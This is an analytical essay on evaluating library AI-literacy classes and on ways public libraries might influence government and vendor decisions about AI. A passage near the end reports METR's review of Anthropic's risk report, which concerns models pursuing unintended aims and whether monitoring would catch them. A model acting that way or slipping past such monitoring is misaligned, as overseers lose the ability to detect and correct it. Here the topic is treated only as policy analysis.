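| Before any class | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| After a class that only increased distrust | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| After a class that improved judgment | 9 | 6 | 15 |

A quiz to compare the classes has to include correct chatbot answers as well as mistakes. Both classes doubled the number of wrong answers the patron rejected, so both would score the same on a quiz made up only of mistakes, even though the first class left the patron no more accurate than before.

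*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested a short set of tips for spotting false stories. In a nationally representative sample of US adults, the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%, and some of the improvement remained measurable several weeks later. The tips also helped a highly educated group in India but had no measurable effect in a largely rural area of northern India, where fewer people used social media.

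Brief teaching can improve adults' judgment, but a lesson that helps one group may not help another. A class that succeeded in Frisco might fail in a town where few patrons have used a chatbot. It is also easier to teach people to judge headlines than chatbot answers, which have no publisher's name and often mix true and false statements.

Far more researchers study AI in schools than in libraries, but even the school research can rarely show cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers that found only 52 (3%) that could. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

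The Stanford review covers learning with AI, such as using a chatbot to study algebra, whereas library classes usually teach how AI works and when to rely on it. The review therefore can't show whether library classes succeed, but it suggests that having many published papers on AI teaching would not be enough to settle the question.

### North Carolina's study with public libraries

The largest new research project on the subject began in summer 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Diane Kelly, interim dean of the university's School of Data and Information Sciences, is running it with the university librarian and the state librarian. The project has five phases and runs into 2028, with two groups of public libraries taking part one after the other.

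drwebdomain.blog's *UNC-Chapel Hill Launches Statewide Study on Libraries and Generative AI* reproduces parts of the announcement, which describes a "planning and pilot study" based on listening, assessment and designing services together with libraries. The researchers want to find out how communities encounter generative AI, what they need and what their libraries have the capacity to offer. North Carolina has 437 library branches across 100 counties, so the project could include the kind of small rural library that surveys and case studies tend to miss.

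This should produce much better evidence on what patrons want than staff interviews can. It could also show whether a library with few employees can keep a class going after the researchers leave. The team uses two groups in sequence, so it can revise materials after the first and see whether the problems recur in the second.

A pilot of this kind can't show whether classes make people more knowledgeable unless the researchers add a comparison. Patrons in the second group might do better than those in the first because the materials were better, the teachers were more experienced, or everyone had had another year to get used to AI. The researchers could randomly choose which libraries go first, then test patrons at all of them before the second group starts. Even then, if there were only a few libraries, one excellent teacher could change the result.

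### A trial that libraries could run

Libraries could get a clearer answer about what people learn when a class has more applicants than places. If 40 people apply for 20 places, the library can draw names at random and offer the others the same class a month or two later. Because chance decides who goes first, the two groups should be similar in age, education and interest in AI. A lottery is also arguably fairer than first come, first served, which favors people who can apply the moment registration opens.

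Everyone would take the same test about a month after the first class and before the second. It could contain 20 chatbot answers to typical reference desk questions, with half the answers correct and none of them used in class. People would decide which answers to rely on and could look things up, as they would at home. Staff would count separately how many correct answers people accepted and how many wrong ones they rejected.

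One class of 20 is too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), the usual formula requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5², or about 63 people in each group. If the standard deviation is four questions, that difference is an average improvement of two questions out of 20. Four classes with 40 applicants each would put 80 people in each group, and 64 would remain if a fifth skipped the test. Five or six classes would be safer, because classmates share a teacher and may do well or badly together.

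The library should compare everyone who was offered an early place with everyone who had to wait, even if some of the first group never came. Leaving out those who never came would make the class look better, because the people who stay are likely to be the most motivated. A small gift card for taking the test would help keep both groups complete.

The same trial could cover the other two aims. To test skill, people could use a chatbot to draft a letter from a fixed set of facts, and a librarian who didn't know which group they were in could score it. To test opting out, each applicant could name one feature they wanted to turn off, and a librarian would look at that setting with them at the test. Someone who tried switching the feature off and then decided to keep it should be counted separately from someone who couldn't find the menu.

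None of this requires access to anyone's conversations with a chatbot. Staff could label tests with numbers and destroy the list of names once they had matched the results to the groups. Taking part would have to be optional, and people who declined should keep the same chance of a place.

A library with four staff probably couldn't fill four classes, but four libraries in a consortium could each run one and share the work of writing the test. The test would need new chatbot answers every year or so. Librarians who check chatbot answers for patrons could make this easier by saving suitable mistakes they already come across, after removing personal details.

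## Whether libraries can improve public oversight of AI

A good library class may help patrons catch a chatbot's mistakes and turn off features they don't want, but it gives them no say in whether the city buys software to rank buildings for safety inspections, or in how OpenAI trains its next model. Some librarians and researchers think libraries could help people gain a say in such decisions.

It is easy to claim too loosely that libraries improve public oversight of AI, because almost any event about AI could count as oversight. Public oversight includes learning what AI systems do, and libraries already teach people about AI in general. Influencing decisions is harder, because a government or company has to make a different decision about AI as a result of something the library did. A well-attended event doesn't count as influence if it only leaves people better informed.

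Public oversight also depends on who makes the decision. City councils normally vote on big contracts in public, and residents can vote the members out. An AI developer is a private company, usually far away, and one library's patrons are a tiny share of the developer's users.

### Five mechanisms

A library could plausibly influence decisions about AI in five ways, each of which works only if every step happens.

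| Mechanism | Steps | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Informed residents press officials | People learn about AI at the library; they find out which AI systems their government uses; they contact officials; officials change course | Contacting officials about a particular system |
| The library hosts public deliberation | A varied group attends; it hears both sides and agrees on recommendations; someone with power over the decision responds | Getting a response from someone with power |
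| Residents take part in local government decisions | The city announces a purchase early enough; the library helps residents prepare; the city gives them a real role; their views change the result | Getting a real role |
| Libraries record and report failures | Staff notice a failure; they record it in a standard way; libraries combine their records; the company fixes the problem | Combining the records |
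| Libraries bargain jointly with vendors | Libraries agree on terms; they are willing to refuse the product; the vendor accepts; someone uses the audit rights | Being willing to refuse |

If four steps are independent and each has a 70% chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is only 24%. A popular class is therefore weak evidence that the whole mechanism works.

### Interviews at three active libraries

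The main evidence on residents' participation comes from three libraries. For *How Could Public Libraries Empower Communities to Participate in Government AI Initiatives?*, Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and Gil-Garcia (2025) interviewed 34 current and former staff, including librarians, IT staff and branch directors, between September and November 2024. Eight worked in Palo Alto, California, 15 in Queens, and 11 at Schaumburg Township District Library in Illinois. Each interview lasted one to two hours and covered the purposes, costs and difficulties of AI programs, and ways to involve residents in AI projects.

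The programs mainly aimed to make people aware of AI and teach them to use it. Palo Alto started with robotics in 2017 and added workshops, lectures and community conversations in 2023. Schaumburg offered an introductory lecture and a recurring workshop on ChatGPT. Queens came closest to oversight, because its staff wanted residents to be able to judge the automated systems that government agencies use to make decisions.

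Huang and colleagues then considered how much say these programs gave residents. They drew on several scales of participation, including a five-level one from the International Association for Public Participation. The table applies the Association's scale to an invented city that is considering buying software to rank buildings for safety inspections.

| Level | What residents get | In the example |
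|---|---|---|
| Inform | Balanced information | A lecture explains how the software works |
| Consult | A chance to comment | The city asks for comments on its plan |
| Involve | A part in the work from start to finish | Tenants meet city staff regularly and learn how their concerns affected the plan |
| Collaborate | A partnership | Tenants and city staff choose the ranking criteria together |
| Empower | The final decision | Residents vote on whether to buy the software |

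The three libraries gave people balanced information, held conversations about AI and collected feedback. Huang and colleagues saw no collaboration or empowerment. Even "consult" may overstate most of what they saw. On this scale, officials consult people about a decision the officials are about to make, so a general discussion of AI doesn't count if no official plans to use the result.

Huang and colleagues argue that informing people lays a foundation for the higher levels of participation. They also cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which has eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control. Arnstein was much harsher about the lower levels, and classed informing and consultation as tokenism if people had no assurance that anyone would act on their views. The three libraries offer little support for Huang and colleagues' more hopeful view, since none had moved from informing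 to collaboration. Queens had arguably gone backward. It once hosted a public hearing on the city's automated systems, but Gascó-Hernández and colleagues found that it had promoted nothing similar in the last few years.

The researchers chose these libraries partly because they had continually offered AI programs and partly because they could get access to them. None is small or rural, and Palo Alto's median household income is almost $195,000. This selection partly strengthens the negative finding, because if three of the most active libraries hadn't got beyond the lower levels, less active ones probably haven't either. But interest in AI classes doesn't necessarily mean interest in oversight. Choosing libraries this way would miss one that offered no AI classes but had a seat on its city's technology board.

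Because the researchers interviewed only staff, they couldn't learn whether anyone who attended a program later wrote to a council member, or whether any official noticed. One researcher coded all the transcripts. For the question about purposes, the coding started from two categories in the team's earlier work, awareness and skills, which partly explains the finding that programs serve those two purposes. The 15 Queens interviews appear to be the same ones used in the team's case study and a separate conference paper, so the three publications shouldn't count as independent results.

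### What the Albany project adds

The interviews are part of a three-year project at the University at Albany's Center for Technology in Government, with the Urban Libraries Council as a partner. Early in the project, Gascó-Hernández and colleagues searched the websites of the Council's 173 members and other public sources up to February 2024. They reviewed 80 AI programs at US libraries. Many were one-off events, and libraries partnered less often with government agencies than with universities, nonprofits or companies. When no agency takes part, residents have no direct way to bring their views into a government decision.

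*UAlbany Study Examines Public Library AI Programs* (University at Albany, September 2026) reports findings suggesting that libraries can help communities evaluate AI critically, understand its risks and take part in decisions about its use. The findings probably come from the national survey report listed in CTG UAlbany's *Publications and Deliverables*.

The conclusion that libraries can improve public oversight of AI is about potential, and the project started from the idea that this potential exists. Its main partner represents libraries. These are reasons to look for specific cases before giving the conclusion much weight. A survey of libraries is a good way to count programs, but a library may not know whether a program affected a city contract a year later. Urban Libraries Council's *Partnership with University at Albany's Center for Technology in Government* describes plans to survey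 and interview the Council's members. If the national survey relied heavily on them, it would overrepresent large city systems.

### Informed residents who press officials

Library classes rarely cover the AI systems that a local government uses, but the "We Are AI" course in Queens included a module on a risk assessment tool from New York's child welfare system. Someone who took the course could have asked the city an informed question about that tool, which a class on writing prompts would not have prepared them to do.

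Schaumburg's library has worked with the League of Women Voters to teach people about AI's effect on politics, according to Route Fifty, which cites the Albany team's case study. The League, a nonpartisan group that registers voters and encourages people to take part in politics, is a good partner because it knows how to get interested people to act. But AI's effect on politics is a different subject from a government's use of AI. A resident who learns to recognize a fake video of a candidate is better protected as a voter, but may still not know what software the village has bought.

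The number of people who contact officials could also be too small to matter. Toronto's library trained 2,400 people in 2025. If one in 50 of them had written to their city councillor about AI, the city's 25 councillors would have received 48 letters, or about two each over the year, which would be easy to ignore. The council would find it much harder to ignore the same 48 people at one meeting about one contract. A library that wants its classes to lead to oversight should therefore tie some of them to pending decisions, by telling people what the city plans to buy and when the council will vote.

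Even then, some people may not come. When the library board in Arlington Heights adopted its AI policy, no member of the public commented. But rules for library staff are a dull subject, and software that affects who gets housing would probably draw more people.

Supporters don't all want the same thing from informed residents. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, the Albany center's research director, told Route Fifty that these residents could help leaders understand how an AI policy would affect them. Sam Helmick, then president of ALA, said that libraries' work could benefit governments by making communities more open to AI programs. Libraries' work may sometimes have that effect, but it can't be the aim of oversight, because residents who understand a system may like it less. If a city supports a library's AI program to reduce opposition, the library is doing the city's public relations. Helmick also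 said that libraries could "kind of slow down that conversation" by including the community, which is much closer to oversight.

### Public discussions at the library

Deliberation requires more than ordinary discussion. A varied group of people hears good arguments on different sides, weighs them and makes recommendations to someone who can act on them. Library events on AI usually don't include all of these steps. In 2023, for example, the New York Public Library held an interactive seminar on AI and global governance with experts from government, journalism, universities and think tanks. People could learn about the subject, but the seminar wasn't tied to a particular decision.

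A new coalition, AI Safety Conversations, hopes to make such events much more common. WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026) presents a September 21 webinar about libraries leading their communities by hosting discussions. The coalition includes libraries, library systems, library associations and groups that teach about AI safety. It argues that conversations about whom AI should serve have rarely included the people it affects most. It offers libraries ready-made discussions, weekly office hours and calls with other libraries. This would help a library with four staff most, because it could host a discussion without spending days preparing.

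WebJunction describes the coalition's aims but doesn't report its results. The events may well teach people something, but it isn't obvious who should receive the conclusions of a discussion about what a good future with AI looks like. For local questions, libraries could fix this fairly easily by asking the council, before the event, to name a decision it hasn't yet made and promise a written reply to residents' recommendations by a certain date. The council might reject the recommendations, but residents would at least know that an official had read them.

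Another problem is that an open invitation attracts people who already care about AI and have a free evening. Organizers of citizens' assemblies often deal with this by inviting people at random and paying them for their time. A library could write to randomly chosen addresses in its area without using anyone's borrowing record. Paying 30 people $100 each would cost $3,000, about 1% of the median library's yearly revenue, so a small library would probably need a grant or a partner.

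Many libraries also have little experience to build on. Columbia SIPA's (2026) assessment of US public libraries, which isn't about AI, lists civic engagement programs among the three most urgent needs, alongside buildings and access to technology. This is a reason to fund the work, but also to doubt that most libraries could start it soon without help.

### Residents in city decisions about AI

The public hearing in Queens is the clearest case of a library helping residents take part in a government's decisions on AI. The library was a member of the mayor's task force on automated decision systems, and residents raised concerns about these systems at the hearing.

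The best-documented result was the library's own "We Are AI" course. The task force reported in November 2019, and that month the mayor created a post to oversee city agencies' use of algorithms. The hearing may have contributed to that decision, but so may the task force's expert members and its other meetings, and the case study doesn't credit the library. Some task force members had complained that the city wouldn't tell them which systems it used. If appointed experts couldn't get that information, residents at a hearing had little chance of discussing specific systems.

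Researchers have seen this gap for years. ACLS's *Democratizing AI* describes a 2021 fellowship to study public engagement with government AI, building on the partnership between the Queens library and New York University. It notes that few case studies existed on how to engage the public on this subject. Four years later, Huang and colleagues described no case in which a library program had changed a government's decision on AI.

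Some libraries already work with bodies that advise local government on technology. In Skokie, Illinois, the village commission that advises on technology cosponsored a library panel for parents about AI. Seattle's Community Technology Advisory Board helped the library there with a series on emerging technologies. Libraries could also use these connections to pass residents' views to local government. In Skokie, for example, librarians could collect questions at the panel, and the commission could put them to the village before its next software purchase.

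Libraries could also help when a city formally reviews a new AI system. In an algorithmic impact assessment, the organization that plans to use a system tries to identify possible harms in advance, and is expected to involve the people the system could affect. A library could host public meetings for the assessment, provide interpreters and keep the documents where residents can find them. This is ordinary library work and doesn't require staff to inspect software.

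In January 2019 Toronto's board of trade made the more ambitious proposal that Toronto Public Library oversee data from a high-tech neighborhood planned by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. Sidewalk Labs dropped its plan in May 2020, so the idea was never properly tested. The library has since accepted a large sponsorship from Google, which would make it harder for residents to see the library as neutral if it oversaw a related company.

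A library's place in local government can cause a similar conflict. Local governments run most US public library systems, so a library's director may answer to the officials whose purchase residents want to question. A library district, such as Schaumburg's, is more independent, but it has no automatic role in what the village buys.

### Keeping a record of AI failures

Complaints from libraries have changed companies' decisions about AI. In 2025 Clarivate adjusted the filters in its Summon search assistant after librarians reported that searches on lynching and genocide failed. Hoopla tightened its collection policy and removed nearly all its summaries of other people's books within days of a news report about AI-generated e-books.

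The effect of librarians' complaints is easier to trace with the search assistant, because almost every step is visible. Jay Singley published the failed searches, so anyone could repeat them, and Clarivate changed the settings about six months after librarians' first reports. With Hoopla, it is difficult to separate the effect of librarians' complaints from that of the news story, since each added to the other.

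In both cases libraries were complaining to a vendor that depends on their money. The filter that blocked the searches belonged to a Microsoft service, but librarians got a change to Clarivate's product. Other companies that rented the same service might have had the same problem. These cases therefore support the idea that libraries can influence library vendors, but they are much weaker evidence that libraries can influence the companies that build the models.

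These successes also depended on people who happened to share what they had seen. Staff at a single library see too few failures to find a pattern. If one reference question in 1,000 revealed a particular fault, staff at the median library system would see it about twice a year and might blame a slow connection. Together, two hundred such libraries would see it about 400 times a year and could tell the vendor which product and which kinds of question were involved.

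A useful record would include the date, the product, a question that reproduces the error, the answer, how a librarian established that the answer was wrong, and whether the company replied. Patron confidentiality limits what staff can write down, so they should reproduce the error with a question in their own words instead of copying the patron's. If the error appears only when the question includes the patron's own details, the library may have to leave it out.

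Libraries could start with the existing AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that accepts reports from anyone. A state library or consortium could gather cases on a simple form each month and send the serious ones to the database and the vendor. An employee would have to check the entries, because a wrong complaint about a vendor's product would make the next one less credible.

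### Bargaining with vendors together

Libraries already have the organizations they need for joint bargaining. Most of a typical library's electronic collections come through its state, so one state contract can set the terms for hundreds of libraries. ALA has also promised to form coalitions to press AI vendors.

Libraries have so far discussed vendors' use of AI more than they have bargained over it. The state libraries in the *State Libraries and AI Technologies Briefing Book and Final Report* discussed it and shared tactics. That is useful preparation, but it doesn't oblige vendors to respond. It is unclear whether any group of libraries has won AI audit rights through joint bargaining.

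Libraries that buy together don't automatically gain control. EBSCO turned on AI features by default even in the databases that Wisconsin provides statewide. A state that wanted a different default would need to put it in the contract before renewal. It could also require the vendor to give notice before adding an AI feature, list the companies that receive patrons' questions, ensure that none of those questions are retained, and allow an independent audit.

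A vendor is more likely to accept these terms if it believes libraries might refuse to buy. A dispute over e-books suggests refusal can work. In November 2019 the publisher Macmillan limited each library system to one copy of a new e-book for its first eight weeks. Many library systems stopped buying Macmillan's e-books in protest, and the company dropped the limit in March 2020. The pandemic had just closed libraries across the country, so the boycott may not have been the only reason.

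Giving up a database is harder than postponing some e-books. Students may need it for an assignment next week, and there may be no close substitute. Libraries could instead threaten to refuse only the AI features, if the vendor can separate them. This threat is more believable because patrons would keep the articles, and a vendor that hopes to charge more for AI would still lose potential revenue.

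To use their audit rights, libraries also need to hire an auditor. Suppose a competent audit of a vendor's data handling costs $60,000. That is about a fifth of the median library's yearly revenue, but 300 libraries could share the audit for $200 each. The auditor could check where patrons' questions go and how long they stay there. The vendor's contract with a model company may keep the auditor out of that company's systems, so libraries should ask about this before signing with the vendor.

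Of the five mechanisms, this one seems the most promising for libraries. They are the customers, they already buy together, and the products affect their own patrons' privacy. But the mechanism covers only products that libraries buy, not the software a police department uses.

### Expertise, trust and consultation for show

One objection to several of the mechanisms is that library staff don't know enough about AI. In OCLC's survey, a quarter of directors of small public libraries didn't use it at all. Huang and colleagues found that the three active libraries struggled to keep staff who could teach AI, and that a program could collapse if such a person left. Some employees were reluctant to get involved because of fears about AI.

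Much of local oversight requires less technical knowledge than this objection assumes. Residents need to know what a system does, what it costs, who checks its mistakes and how to appeal. Librarians are good at finding contracts, meeting papers and news reports that answer such questions. They need outside help to judge a vendor's technical claims. Libraries often bring in guest speakers for AI events, and volunteers can keep the cost close to zero. But a volunteer may work for a company or campaign group with an interest in the answer, so the library should ask about such ties before the event.

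Another objection is that libraries will lose public trust if they take positions on AI. People trust librarians partly because they don't seem to be selling anything. A library can host a debate without taking a side, as many do when they hold candidate forums before elections, but its choice of partner still matters. Andres Ramirez of the AI Safety Awareness Project presented WebJunction's webinar, and the related reading leans toward alarm, with news stories about a hack and about an Anthropic researcher who quit over AI fears. A library that uses the coalition's materials should add something by people who think that the risks are exaggerated or that delay would do more harm. If it uses an AI company's course, it should add something by people who are more worried about the risks.

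The trust objection applies much less to bargaining with vendors. A library that demands privacy for its patrons is fulfilling its existing duty to protect them, not taking a side in a political dispute.

The most serious worry is that officials will consult residents for show. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Delgado and others, which found that most participatory AI projects asked people for their preferences and values instead of giving them full ownership. In their separate paper on Queens, Huang and colleagues discuss "participation washing," in which governments or companies exploit the participation of marginalized people. Taking part is harder for these people, since they may have to arrange transport, follow a meeting in a second language, or speak in front of experts who use unfamiliar terms. Their effort is wasted if the city has already signed the contract.

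Libraries can make a meeting easier to attend by providing interpreters, plain-language documents and a branch close to home, but they can't make officials listen. A library can best protect itself by setting conditions before it agrees to host, including that the decision is still open and that officials will reply publicly. If the city refuses, the library can offer an information session and call it that. Insisting on these conditions would be difficult for a library whose budget is set by the city council. Publishing them as a standing policy would help, because the director could point to the policy instead of accusing an official of bad faith.

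### City purchases and AI developers

The last objection is that no local body can inspect an advanced AI model. This is correct for the models themselves. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

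The review shows that this kind of scrutiny requires both expertise and access to unpublished evidence. METR needed specialists who could judge whether Anthropic's methods would detect a dangerous model, and they were not confident that those methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A librarian has only the public evidence and could have formed too favorable an impression even after reading it carefully. More training for library staff would not solve this, because they would still lack METR's access.

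People can answer some questions about a city's AI purchase without examining the model itself. In the inspection example, the city could run the software on buildings inspected last year and count how many serious hazards it would have ranked near the bottom. Residents could ask for the results by neighborhood. They could also ask whether an inspector can overrule the ranking and what the city will do if the vendor changes the model. A library can help people find and understand these results, even if no one there knows how the model works.

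Libraries could therefore plausibly help oversee city purchases of AI, but there is no evidence that they have changed any. North Carolina's study could supply some. According to GovTech's *UNC to Partner With Public Libraries for Statewide AI Study* (2026), the researchers will examine local responses to AI. They could follow a few city purchases from announcement to signed contract, comparing places with and without library sessions, and interview both officials and residents. Even a handful of cases might show where the process usually fails.

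A library can influence AI developers only through other people and organizations, whose actions it doesn't control. Residents might press a member of Congress, who might vote for a law that gives independent evaluators access to models. A vendor that needs to keep its library customers might demand better terms from the company that supplies its model. Librarians' records of failures might help a skilled researcher find the cause.

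Developers can also choose to consult the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. They did this online, without libraries, and Anthropic decided which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Libraries could help such exercises reach people who would never see an online invitation, but they could not make a company consult the public or follow the results.
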